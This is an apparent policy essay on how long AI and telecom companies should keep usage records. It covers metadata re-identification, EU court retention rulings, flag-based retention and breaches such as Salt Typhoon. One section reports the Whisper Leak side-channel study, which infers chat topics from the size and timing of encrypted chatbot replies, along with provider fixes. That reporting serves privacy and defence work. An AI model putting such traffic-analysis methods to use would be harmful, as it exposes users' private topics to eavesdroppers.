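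Investigators can link AI accounts that share an IP address, a payment card or a device, just as they can link phones that call each other. Some of these links, like some phone numbers, connect many people. A rule that let police see every account that had used a suspect's IP address could take in a whole university or thousands of customers of a mobile network. Few people share a payment card, so following a card is much safer. A rule that lets investigators follow these links should exclude any IP address that more than a small number of accounts have used.

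### How few locations single out a person

A phone's location history identifies its owner even more easily than its list of calls. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) examined mobile phone records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, each giving a place and a time. Four records were enough to single out nearly 75% of frequent callers, because nobody else in the data had been at all four places at those times. With more records, the share levelled off at almost 80%. Frequent callers made up only 37% of Shenzhen's users. The others left fewer records, so they were harder to identify.

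To put a name to a record that has been singled out, someone must first know where the person was on four occasions. A colleague might know this from two meetings, a lunch and a train journey, and could then see the rest of the record, including where the phone's owner spends the night. Deleting names and phone numbers from a location log therefore protects people very little.

An AI company doesn't know which mast a phone is using unless its app asks for the phone's location. It gets a series of IP addresses, which may show a user moving from home broadband to an office network and then to a hotel in another city. This trail is much coarser than a phone's, and the Shenzhen figures don't apply to it. A rule requiring AI companies to record precise device location would remove this difference, and the location would rarely help show what the AI system had done.

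### What encrypted AI traffic reveals

Data that nobody thinks of as a field in a record can also expose users. Most chatbots send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, so the words appear gradually on the screen. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or arrival time. An internet provider, a government with access to its network or someone on the same public Wi-Fi can record both.

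In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this was enough to recognise a topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

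The researchers scored the classifiers on how many of the target chats they found and how few false alarms they raised. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored more than 97%. The six lowest scores, between 71% and 84%, were for two Amazon models, three Google models and one Microsoft model.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one chat in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could catch between 5% and 20% of those chats with no false alarms. They rightly advise reading this projection conservatively. The test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from a rate of, say, one in 5,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the target chats would still flag ten innocent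 ones for each real one. So although the experiment shows that the topic leaks, it doesn't establish that anyone could reliably pick out a few people from a whole country's traffic.

The researchers began warning AI providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any provider made a fix. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that OpenAI's systems now add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, and that Microsoft and Mistral did much the same. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, the padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the padding enough to make the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending several words at a time also helps, and Google, Anthropic and Alibaba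 already did this, probably for other reasons. Some providers declined to change anything, and others never replied.

More recent work sorts all traffic by type rather than recognising one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten small open-weight models on their own server and gave them 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarising, writing code and logical puzzles. A classifier using only the encrypted replies put prompts left out of its training into the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

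The same researchers watched teams of AI agents work on ten kinds of task, including fixing software and analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from the team's traffic about 85% of the time, and from one agent's traffic alone 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. But when the researchers trained the classifier on one form of organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Real conditions would vary much more. Real users also ask about more than six kinds of thing, and an eavesdropper has to work out where each conversation begins and ends, which the experiment took as given.

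Some researchers want to use the leak for oversight. *ANT* (2026) offers a dataset for judging from traffic alone what an AI agent is doing and how risky it is, so that organisations can oversee agents without inspecting what users write. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, reviews the earlier studies and concludes that such analysis comes "uncomfortably close to the content". One of those studies inferred the topic of 53% of replies.

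A normal AI usage record contains much less than this traffic, because it has one token count for the whole reply instead of a size and time for every piece. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave their classifier only the total traffic in the reply, it found the right category 37% of the time, about twice as often as by guessing. With only the total traffic in the request, which mostly reflects the length of the prompt, it was right 52% of the time. That second figure is partly a product of the test, since prompts that asked for a summary were far longer than the rest. Still, a token count for each request reveals slightly more than it appears to. The size and timing of the separate pieces reveal far more, and no company needs them to bill a customer, so a retention rule should exclude them by name. The exclusion should also apply to internet providers, because they carry the same traffic.

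### One user's week

Ruth is a fictional bookkeeper who uses an AI service at work and at home. The service records each request separately, and the table shows the totals for each sitting. The safety score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the chat breaks the rules.

| Time | Requests | Tokens in | Tokens out | Tools | Topic label | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
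| Monday, 09:10–16:45 | 38 | 61,000 | 17,000 | Spreadsheet | Bookkeeping | 0.01 |
| Tuesday, 23:40–01:15 | 22 | 2,400 | 15,000 | Web search | Financial fraud | 0.71 |
| Wednesday, 12:35–12:50 | 3 | 48,000 | 1,900 | File reader | Financial fraud | 0.64 |
| Thursday, 22:05–23:30 | 17 | 2,100 | 12,500 | Web search | Employment law | 0.02 |
| Sunday, 10:00–11:20 | 9 | 6,800 | 5,200 | Document editor | Formal letter | 0.01 |

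Suppose the log contains only times and token counts. Anyone reading it can see that Ruth uses the service during office hours on Monday and is still awake after one o'clock on Tuesday night. On Tuesday and Thursday she asks short questions and gets long answers. On Wednesday she enters a long text and gets back a short one, which is probably a summary. If earlier weeks show only office hours, something clearly changed on Tuesday. It could be an illness, an exam or a new hobby.

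The names of the tools add a little detail. They confirm that Ruth gave the service a file on Wednesday, and they show that she was looking things up at night and writing something on Sunday. Nobody could yet tell what any of it was about. That would change if the log also included what was passed to each tool, because search terms are content, and file names usually are too.

With the topic labels, a reader can piece together a story from the log. A bookkeeper reads about financial fraud late at night, runs documents through the service in her lunch break, asks about employment law and writes a formal letter. Two high safety scores suggest that she is planning a fraud and worrying about losing her job.

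In fact, Ruth had found invoices at work that looked false. On Tuesday she asked how invoice fraud works, and on Wednesday she had the service check copies of the invoices. On Thursday she asked whether the law protects employees who report their employer, and on Sunday she wrote the report. Every label is correct, but together they suggest a false story that only the chats could correct. If her employer paid for the account and could see the labels, it might learn of her suspicions before she reported them.

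Adding topic labels turned the log into a summary of content. Suppose Ruth had asked a different question of the same length at the same moment. Her account, IP address, the time and the number of input tokens would stay the same, so those fields don't reveal what she asked. The label would change completely. The number of output tokens and the choice of tools might change somewhat, because they depend on what the model had to do, which is also why the traffic experiments work. A legislator who wants to exclude content could test each field this way, and would then treat topic labels as content even though they don't quote the user.

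Safety scores fail the test too, although a score reveals less than a label. A score of 0.71 shows that a classifier detected signs of possible harm in the chat. If the company keeps a separate score for each kind of harm, the category with the highest score is in effect a topic label.

### Recording, coarsening or leaving out

A drafter who finds a field too revealing can keep it in a coarser form. For example, the rule can require a region instead of an address, or a monthly total instead of one entry per request.

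Experience with location data suggests that coarsening records does not easily reconcile usefulness with privacy. *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* (2018) asked experts how useful phone metadata would be to them at different levels of detail, and calculated how easily someone could re-identify a person at each level. The most useful data were also the riskiest. Even when the data gave only a ZIP code and an hour, an outsider who knew 7% of a person's records could pick out the rest.

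*YJMob100K*, a dataset published for research, follows 100,000 phone users in a Japanese metropolitan area for 75 days. It coarsens the records by rounding locations to 500-metre squares and times to half an hour, and it keeps the area and the dates secret. The rounding alone would probably not protect people, since half an hour is more precise than the hour used in the 2018 study. Hiding the area and the dates helps more, because an outsider who knows where somebody was on a given Tuesday can't tell which day in the data to look at. Investigators need the real dates, so a retention rule can't hide them.

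Whether a less precise field is still useful depends on its purpose. A partial IP address is of little use for tracing a suspect. Removing the last of the four numbers in an IPv4 address leaves up to 256 possible addresses, each of which many customers may share. Rounding the time to the hour causes a similar problem, because the provider may have assigned the address to more than one customer within that hour. A rule meant for tracing should therefore require the full address and the exact time, and limit the intrusion in other ways, such as a short retention period or storage apart from the rest of the log.

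Token counts are easier to coarsen. A daily total for each account would hide the difference between Ruth's short questions and her long document, but would still show when an account's usage suddenly rose to a hundred times its normal level. It would miss misuse spread thinly across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, and synchronised timing was one of the clues that connected the accounts. The company needs exact times while it looks for such patterns. That is a reason for it to keep detailed counts briefly for its own use, but a weak reason for a law to make it keep them for months so that police can consult them.

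In a log of ordinary users' activity, recording a general tool name such as "web search" is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't detailed enough to reconstruct an accident. After an agent deletes a database, the database's owner needs to know exactly which command the agent ran, not just that it used a "database tool". The full record can be kept by the customer whose systems the agent was working on, who has the strongest reason to want it and already has access to most of what it contains.

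Topic labels are the best candidate for leaving out of the record. They add little to an inquiry about a known account, because investigators with the right authority can request the chats themselves while the company still has them. Labels are mainly useful for searching everyone's records for a subject, which is also where they do the most harm. A company may need them briefly to run its safety checks, but a retention rule need not require the company to keep them.

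Deciding whether to keep safety scores is harder, because deleting them can hide repeated misuse. A company needs to record whom it bans and roughly why, or it can't recognise them if they return. It could keep each ban and the reviewer's reason for it, and delete the scores of everyone it took no action against. If it keeps a score, it should keep the chat for as long. Ruth could quickly clear herself with the text of Tuesday's conversation, but not if only the 0.71 score were still on file a year later.

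## Deciding whose records to keep and for how long

Lawmakers can require companies to keep the same fields for every customer or for a few hundred suspects, and for two weeks or two years. They can choose among four approaches. *General retention* covers everyone. *Targeted retention* covers only people, places or periods that meet stated criteria. A *preservation order* stops a company from deleting particular records once someone suspects a crime. If lawmakers impose no duty, companies keep what they need for their business.

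Suppose a fraudster phones a pensioner in March, and she goes to the police in July. Under a general mandate to keep all call records for six months, the phone company still has the record. Under targeted retention, it has the record only if the fraudster, or the area he called from, already met the criteria in March. A preservation order in July saves whatever the company hasn't yet deleted, which may be nothing. If the company keeps only what it needs for business, it may keep the record of a call it charged for individually until he can no longer dispute the bill, but it has little reason to keep the record if he paid a flat rate.

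The EU's ePrivacy directive of 2002 requires telecom companies to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the communication, with exceptions for billing and a few other purposes. Governments may depart from this rule only where necessary and proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice has been ruling since 2014 on which departures are lawful.

### What the EU court has allowed

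In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court annulled the data retention directive. It accepted that fighting serious crime was an important aim but found that the directive went further than strictly necessary. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) sets out the reasons. The directive covered people with no connection to any crime and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy, such as those between lawyers and clients. It didn't define serious crime or limit what authorities could do with the data. It also let countries choose any period from six months to two years without considering how long each type of data stays useful.

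Many national retention laws survived that judgment. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British laws, the court held that national laws must meet similar standards. They could not require general retention of traffic and location data to fight even serious crime. They could require targeted retention if they limited the types of data, the means of communication, the people affected and how long the data was kept.

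*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) turned these rulings into a scale. The more a set of records can reveal about someone's private life, the more important the reason for keeping them must be. Names and addresses reveal little, so a country can require companies to keep them for everyone to help solve any crime. A complete set of traffic and location data reveals a great deal, so a country can require companies to keep it for everyone only while the country faces a genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable.

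Governments and the European Commission then tried to widen the national security exception. The Commission argued that the most serious crimes should count as threats to national security. The court disagreed, because a threat to national security arises from particular circumstances and can pass, whereas the risk of serious crime is permanent, so an exception for it would never end. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms that EU law precludes the general and indiscriminate retention* (2022) describes the case, which arose from an appeal by an Irishman serving a life sentence for murder.

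Supporters of a mild mandate can learn most from the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022). Germany had cut the retention period to ten weeks for most data and four weeks for location data. Its law excluded content, websites visited and email data, exempted 1,300 bodies such as telephone helplines, and set strict rules on storage and access. The court still treated this as general retention because the law covered practically the whole population, including lawyers, doctors and journalists.

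Germany's best argument was that its retention period was short. The court replied that a few weeks of records can show where people live, whom they meet and how they spend their days. The court judges a type of record by what it can generally reveal, because nobody can tell how much one person's records reveal until someone reads them, and by then the company has stored them. Strict access rules don't justify general retention either, because the court treats storing records and consulting them as separate intrusions that each need their own justification. A drafter who wants to satisfy the court therefore has to do more than shorten the period and restrict access.

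The court relaxed its limits on retaining IP addresses in *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024). A French agency, Hadopi, used IP addresses to find people who shared copyrighted films and music online, and asked internet providers for their names. Most of these offences were minor, and the 2020 judgment had allowed the general retention of IP addresses only for serious crime or security threats. The court now held that a country could require it for any crime if companies kept the addresses in "genuinely watertight separation" from other data. An internet provider would then store the list of who had which address so that nobody could combine it with, say, the customer's location history. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) notes that the full court heard the case, which it does only rarely, when a case is exceptionally important.

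After these judgments, EU countries can require the following:

| What companies keep | About whom | For which aim | For how long | Main judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and other basic identity data | Everyone | Any crime | No fixed limit | 2020 |
| IP addresses of the person connecting, separated from other data | Everyone | Any crime | No longer than strictly necessary | 2024 |
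| IP addresses of the person connecting, without that separation | Everyone | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | No longer than strictly necessary | 2020, 2022 |
| Traffic and location data | People, places or other groups chosen by objective criteria | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | No longer than strictly necessary; renewable | 2016, 2020, 2022 |
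| Traffic and location data that companies already hold, under a preservation order | Anyone whose data could shed light on a particular offence or threat | Serious crime, national security | A set period | 2020, 2022 |
| Traffic and location data | Everyone | A genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable | No longer than strictly necessary; renewable while the threat lasts | 2020 |

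Countries can combine these measures. They can't avoid such limits entirely by moving retention outside the scope of EU law, because the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, requires general retention to have safeguards as strong as those for secret surveillance.

### The Advocate General's proposal

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 September 2026 would extend the 2024 judgment from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. The case, *Académie Fiscale*, concerns Belgium's 2022 law, which requires telecom providers to keep user data for 12 months, according to MLex (2026). The questions before the court cover only the parts of the law meant to combat fraud and protect networks, not Belgium's retention of data by geographical area. The judgment may therefore not settle whether retention that covers nearly a whole country still counts as targeted.

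According to Berthélémy and Lund, Szpunar reasons that under the present rules a company may have to hold separate sets of records for national security, serious crime and ordinary crime, with much of the same data in each. He considers this a burden on companies and a source of leaks and misuse. He wants courts to look at how companies store data as well as what it contains. With the watertight separation he proposes, countries could require general retention for any purpose the ePrivacy directive recognises, including the prosecution of ordinary crime. The Belgian law doesn't require this separation, which is one reason he considers it unlawful.

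Berthélémy and Lund reply that the overlapping sets of records exist because the court gave in to governments and added one exception after another.

Separation also protects people less when applied to telephone records. A list showing which customer had which IP address reveals little until someone connects it to what the customer did online. A list of the numbers one phone called can reveal an illness by itself, as the Stanford volunteers' records did, and four entries in a location history can be enough to single out its owner. Both would still be revealing even if companies kept them completely separate. So if the court took Szpunar's condition literally, countries might be able to keep much less under it than they hope.

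The European Data Protection Board read the 2024 judgment the opposite way, warning against using it to justify keeping more revealing data. The board's view seems better, because the judgment depended on how little an isolated IP address reveals. Scholars disagree about how broadly the judgment applies even to IP addresses. Some see a change of doctrine, while others think it applies only to cases much like Hadopi's.

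The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by 20 November 2026, when Berthélémy and Lund published their critique. But Szpunar also advised the court in the Hadopi case and persuaded it to change its position, so governments have some reason to hope he will do so again.

### Why governments call targeting unworkable

Few countries have seriously tried targeted retention. Estonia called the criteria for targeting impractical in 2023. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, governments that replied to a 2025 survey by the Council's presidency objected that targeting would weaken investigations, would be technically difficult and could cause constitutional problems. They would rather vary the retention period by type of data and add strict rules on access. Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation, points out that limiting the period doesn't count as targeting under the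 court's rulings.

In *SpaceNet*, the court answered that governments had understood targeting too narrowly, because police needn't know in advance who will commit a crime or where. A law can target people who are under investigation, or whose past convictions for serious crimes suggest a high risk of reoffending. It can also target areas with a high rate of serious crime, and places such as airports, stations and ports, where companies would keep the data of everybody who used a phone there. Countries may use other objective criteria, as long as these don't bring back general retention. The court added that difficulty in defining the criteria didn't justify keeping everyone's data.

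This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. If somebody with no criminal record kills a neighbour in a quiet village, neither kind of criterion is likely to have preserved the killer's phone records. The court replies that investigations rely on many methods, and that police would still have identity data, IP addresses and preservation orders. That will be enough in only some cases. A French Senate report found that about 20 countries had described their practical needs to the court in its main retention cases, so the judges had heard about these problems.

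Area criteria can also be unfair. Recorded crime depends partly on where police look for it, and areas with high rates are often poor or home to ethnic minorities, though the court thought an average rate of serious crime was unconnected with any discriminatory factor. The Law Society of Ireland's *GD judgment and privacy rights* explains that an area-based measure catches everyone who lives in, works in or wanders into the area. A resident's phone might produce a year of records, while a visitor who came to commit a burglary would leave an hour's worth.

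### Preservation orders

Preservation orders avoid much of this guesswork, because investigators choose the records after they have a reason to look. The court allows these orders from the first stage of an investigation into a serious crime, and they needn't be limited to suspects. After a murder, police could have companies preserve the records of the victim, people the victim had been in touch with, and phones near the scene.

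Such orders last 90 days in Spain and can be extended for another 90. In Portugal they last three months at first and up to a year in total. This gives investigators time to get permission to read the data, provided the company has not already deleted it. France appears to get round this problem by letting police freeze records that companies already have to keep for national security, and then use them in criminal cases. That would undermine the court's rulings, which forbid using such data for the less important aim of fighting crime.

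Mildebrath and González Vidal mention another alternative under discussion, the login trap. Police who find a fraudulent account on an online service ask the service to record the IP address at the next login, then immediately ask the internet provider who is using that address. The method needs no archive, because both companies supply fresh data. It could work well for AI services, because many people use them every week, but it fails if the suspect has abandoned the account.

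A preservation order can also be broad. In May 2025 a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, although their owners had nothing to do with the dispute, and it applied to new chats until late September. A law that offers preservation orders as the milder choice should therefore limit how many accounts one order can cover.

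### How old the records are when police ask

The best evidence on retention periods is the age of the data that police request. Figures that countries gave the European Commission for its 2011 evaluation suggest that about 70% of the retained data was no more than three months old when authorities first asked for it, and about 90% was no more than six months old. Extending the period from three months to six served about another 20% of requests. Extending it from six months to two years served at most another 10%, but a company with steady traffic would have to store four times as many records.

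These percentages probably make short periods look slightly better than they are. Police rarely request data that they know a company has deleted, and some countries required companies to keep data for only six months or a year. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police most often asked for data up to a year old in countries with a mandate, and for data three to six months old in countries without one. This suggests that what police ask for depends partly on what companies keep. However, only Estonia and Germany had statistics on the age of requested data, and most requests in both countries were for data up to six months old, even though Estonia had a one-year mandate and Germany had none in operation.

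The average also does not show differences between crimes. Some police forces want longer periods for cybercrime, fraud and child abuse images, because these offences often come to light late. The figures count requests but do not measure their importance, so the oldest 10% may include some of the most serious cases. Still, they are a reasonable basis for a default of about six months for telephone records, and anyone who wants longer should have to show which crimes need it.

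Requests for AI records may concern older events than requests for telephone records. A telephone record often comes from the crime itself, such as a threatening call, whereas people may use AI while preparing a crime. Someone could have a model write malware in January, use the malware in May and come to the attention of police in August. If logs were kept for six months, the January record would be gone by then. But when an AI agent carries out the attack itself, the record dates from the crime, as it does with a threatening call. No AI company appears to publish the age of the records that police request, so legislators can only guess whether the telecom percentages apply to AI.

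### Keeping records of all AI users

The EU judgments above mostly concern telecom companies. A chatbot provider probably doesn't count as one under the ePrivacy directive, so the General Data Protection Regulation would govern its records. This may make little difference, because in 2020 the court also rejected general retention for companies that host online content, which fall under the regulation.

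By the court's logic, an AI company could have to keep every account holder's name and contact details. IP addresses are harder to classify, because an internet provider's list shows only that a customer had a certain address, while an AI company's log shows that the customer was using AI at that moment. Months of such entries show a user's routine, so a court would probably treat them, and records of request times, models used and tools called, like traffic data.

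A general mandate could avoid much of this problem by requiring providers to keep only the IP addresses from sign-up and the latest few logins. Police could then often trace the account holder, but nobody could reconstruct months of activity from the log. However, police could not always tell who was using a shared or stolen account on a particular day in the past.

Keeping records on everyone removes the risk of choosing the wrong group, but it still misses people who run an open-weight model on their own computer. It also includes lawyers, doctors and journalists, which concerned the court in *SpaceNet*. Germany exempted helplines by having them apply for a place on a register. An AI law could exempt a counselling chatbot in the same way, because the exemption would apply to the service. Exempting every doctor who uses an ordinary chatbot would be much harder, since the company would first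 have to find out which users were doctors.

### Choosing accounts by capability or amount of use

A narrower rule could cover only the most dangerous capabilities. For example, if an AI company's model gave detailed answers about dangerous viruses only to vetted laboratories, a law could require the company to keep full usage records for those laboratories alone. This resembles the court's example of an airport, where the people passing through aren't suspected of anything but the place is unusually vulnerable. People who don't enter the airport leave no records there.

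This criterion has a clearer link to serious harm than the other possible criteria for AI. Users know about the condition before they accept it, so the records may deter misuse. But the rule would miss someone who steals a laboratory's login, tricks an ordinary model into answering, or splits a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions. The identity check could also discriminate, since a company that accepts passports from only some countries would exclude researchers for reasons unrelated to what they plan to do.

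Lawmakers would also have to keep the category small. A definition such as "able to help with a cyberattack" could cover any model that writes good software. As ordinary models improved, a fixed definition would cover more users until the targeted rule became a general one. Naming particular restricted services and reviewing the list every year would be safer than defining a level of ability.

Accounts above a usage threshold are easier to identify, because AI companies already count tokens for billing. But heavy use has no general connection with crime. A threshold makes sense only for harms that need scale, such as copying a model's abilities through millions of exchanges. Even then, people can stay below it by spreading the work over many accounts, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing. The threshold would also cover a popular homework app that sends all its users' requests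 under one API key.

A token threshold could discriminate unintentionally. Many models split text in languages such as Burmese into far more tokens than the same text in English, so people who write in those languages would reach the threshold with less writing. Blind people who have a model describe their surroundings all day would also reach it sooner. Counting requests instead of tokens would reduce the language problem but not the problem for blind users.

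The court's criteria for people and places would work poorly for AI. To keep the records of people with serious convictions, AI companies would need a police list of those people and a way to match it to accounts, many of which have only an email address attached. The companies would then learn which of their customers have serious convictions. A rule based on high-crime areas makes even less sense, because where someone types a prompt has little to do with where the harm occurs, and a VPN can hide the user's location.

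### Keeping records of flagged accounts

AI companies can also target retention at accounts that their safety systems have flagged. A flag often comes before any police inquiry, so the company can preserve evidence that it would otherwise delete within weeks.

The weakness is the number of false flags. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people planning serious fraud. A classifier flags 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 800 fraudsters and about 50,000 innocent users, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts belong to fraudsters. The company would still keep extra records on only about one account in 200, which is far less intrusive than keeping them on all 10 million. But the rule would miss 200 fraudsters, and a flag would be very weak evidence against anyone.

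Human review would help. If reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent users and none of the 800 fraudsters, about 2,500 innocent accounts would remain. At five minutes an account, the review would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of one person's full-time work. A large AI company could afford that, but a small one perhaps could not.

Safety classifiers would wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Security researchers, crime novelists and people asking how to escape a violent partner all use words that these classifiers are designed to detect. A classifier trained mostly on English may also misread slang or other languages. Companies should therefore test how often their systems wrongly flag different groups before a law attaches consequences to being flagged.

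The 2020 judgment also limits how a government could use such flags. A law can require telecom companies to automatically analyse everyone's traffic and location data only when there is a genuine threat to national security. The criteria must be reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must check each match before anyone acts against the individual. A law that ordered AI companies to scan all use to decide whose records to keep could fail this test if its aim was ordinary policing. A law that applied only to flags the companies already raise for their own safety work would have a better chance of passing, though the court hasn't considered one.

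The retention period could depend on how strong the suspicion is. When an account is flagged, the company might keep its records for 30 days, long enough for someone to review the flag. If the reviewer found a serious threat, the company could keep the records for six months, and police could seek a preservation order if they needed them for longer. If the reviewer found nothing, or nobody reviewed the flag in time, the ordinary deletion date would apply again. A company that fell behind on reviews would then lose evidence, which would give it a reason to employ enough reviewers.

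## Storing records securely and keeping them accurate

A company that keeps a record for six months has to protect it that whole time, and the record still has to be correct when an investigator reads it. Telecom has a poor history on both counts. Hackers copied the call records of nearly all of one American phone company's mobile customers, and Danish police gave courts faulty phone data for years.

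### Where the records are stored

A law can leave the records with each company, gather them in a government database or have an outside firm hold them.

| Who holds the records | Risk of theft | Search across companies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | A break-in exposes one company's customers, but there are many systems to defend | Investigators must ask each company | Every company needs secure storage, which is hardest on small ones |
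| Government | One break-in exposes everyone | Easy, including for searches with little justification | One storage system, plus the work of transferring and converting every company's data |
| Outside firm | One break-in can expose the customers of many companies | Possible if the law allows it | Companies share the expense but must also check the firm |

The NSA's bulk programme used a government database, which let analysts follow contacts from one phone company's customers to another's. Police rarely need to do that for an ordinary request. They have a phone number or an IP address, look up which company it belongs to and ask that company. Leaving the records with the companies is therefore the best default. As a compromise, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act also provides for a filter that runs one query across several companies' records and passes on only the matching results.

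This default does less to limit the damage from a break-in for AI than for telephones, because a few AI companies serve so many people. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about seven times the number of mobile customers AT&T had when it lost their records.

An outside firm can often afford better security than a small company, but thieves also have a reason to try the same attack on all its clients. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to target about 165 organisations, including AT&T, that stored data with the cloud company Snowflake.

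### The theft of AT&T's call records

Between 14 and 25 April 2024, hackers copied AT&T's call and text records from its Snowflake account, according to SecurityWeek's *AT&T Data Breach*. The records covered nearly all its mobile customers from May to October 2022 and on 2 January 2023. They showed which numbers each customer had been in contact with, and some included location data. They didn't contain names or the content of calls or texts. But it is easy to match a number to a name, as senators pointed out in a letter to AT&T (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2024) and the Stanford researchers had already shown by experiment.

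The usual figure of 110 million victims is a count of customers from AT&T's annual report, as Urgent Communications' *Massive Snowflake-linked attack exposes data on nearly 110M AT&T customers* (2024) explains. The records probably cover more people than that, because the other party to a call may use a different phone company.

The hackers needed only a username and password, because the database didn't require a second proof of identity (Krebs on Security, 2024). According to its regulatory filing, quoted by JD Supra, AT&T learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have its call logs. The copying continued until 25 April. AT&T told the public on 12 July and said it had waited because of national security and public safety concerns.

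This theft shows why a retention law needs a maximum period as well as a minimum. When the copying began, the newest of these records was 15 months old. If AT&T had deleted every copy after 12 months, the hackers would have found none of them. The United States has no general retention mandate, so the theft isn't an example of a mandate going wrong.

### Salt Typhoon

US officials link a far larger series of break-ins to the Chinese government, which denies it. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine American telecom and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). The FBI assessed in 2025 that they had targeted more than 80 countries (Nextgov/FCW, *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*, 2026).

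The hackers obtained call records, some people's calls and messages, and information about wiretaps. News reports often do not distinguish between these. A joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirms that the hackers stole customer call records from multiple companies and says they also accessed the private communications of "a limited number of individuals", mostly in government or politics. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025) makes the much broader claim that China could monitor virtually every phone call and listen in at will.

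The FBI and CISA state that the hackers copied certain information that police had requested under court orders. Nextgov/FCW reports that they also compromised several carriers' "lawful intercept" systems, which are used for court-ordered wiretaps. Access to such a system could show a foreign government which of its agents the United States was watching. That may not have been the goal, since Fortune (2024) reported that officials in December 2024 thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information.

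A secret 2022 report for CISA warned about weaknesses in US phone networks, including SS7, an old system for routing calls between networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that Congress could have prevented the break-ins if CISA had published the report. But former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for early reconnaissance, not to break in. Mandatory security standards might still have helped if they had covered more than SS7. The White House said that at one company a single administrator account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

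T-Mobile limited the damage by looking for intruders. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable to a compromised machine in a data centre near Seattle, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

The US regulatory response didn't last. According to the privacy group EPIC (2025), the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the law requiring carriers to assist with wiretaps also requires them to protect the data involved. The commission rescinded its new rules that November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell also says that AT&T and Verizon stopped a security firm from giving her its assessments of their networks. In December 2025 Senator Mark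 Warner was still getting conflicting reports on whether the hackers were gone.

The hackers found wiretap systems at the carriers because US law requires carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps. Canada's Bill C-22 could require an AI company to build a similar system for its users' prompts. If staff instead extracted the data for each approved request, the company would respond more slowly, but an intruder would have no permanent access system to take over.

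### Faulty phone data in Danish courts

Since 2007, Danish telecom companies have had to keep traffic and location data for a year. When police get a court order for some of it, the companies send files to a national police unit, which was called the Telecenter. From November 2010, the unit converted these files into a standard table for investigators and courts.

The conversion was difficult because each company had designed its records for its own billing and network. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) reports that the police received 100 different file formats between 2011 and 2019, with 30 ways of writing a date. One employee was responsible for keeping the software compatible with these formats.

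Some tables reached investigators with rows missing. To save time, the unit had set a timer that sent each table after a fixed period, such as an hour, and the software didn't check whether the conversion had finished. A software update also made the program skip sections of files. Another fault moved phone masts on the map, mostly by about 220 metres.

The companies' original data had errors too. Some companies had moved masts without updating the recorded position, and the newspaper *Politiken* found one mast whose address and coordinates were more than 100 kilometres apart. Some companies also left out calls made over newer internet-based services.

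A shift of 220 metres would rarely matter, because a mast can serve phones several kilometres away. But a missing row could make a truthful defendant appear to be lying, for example if he said he had phoned his mother from home at the time of a burglary and the record of that call was missing.

Local police had reported discrepancies for some time, but the Telecenter treated them as temporary faults or user mistakes. It corrected the conversion error in March 2019, and defence lawyers learned of it in June. Rigspolitiet, the national police, later admitted that for years investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges hadn't known about errors and risks in the data.

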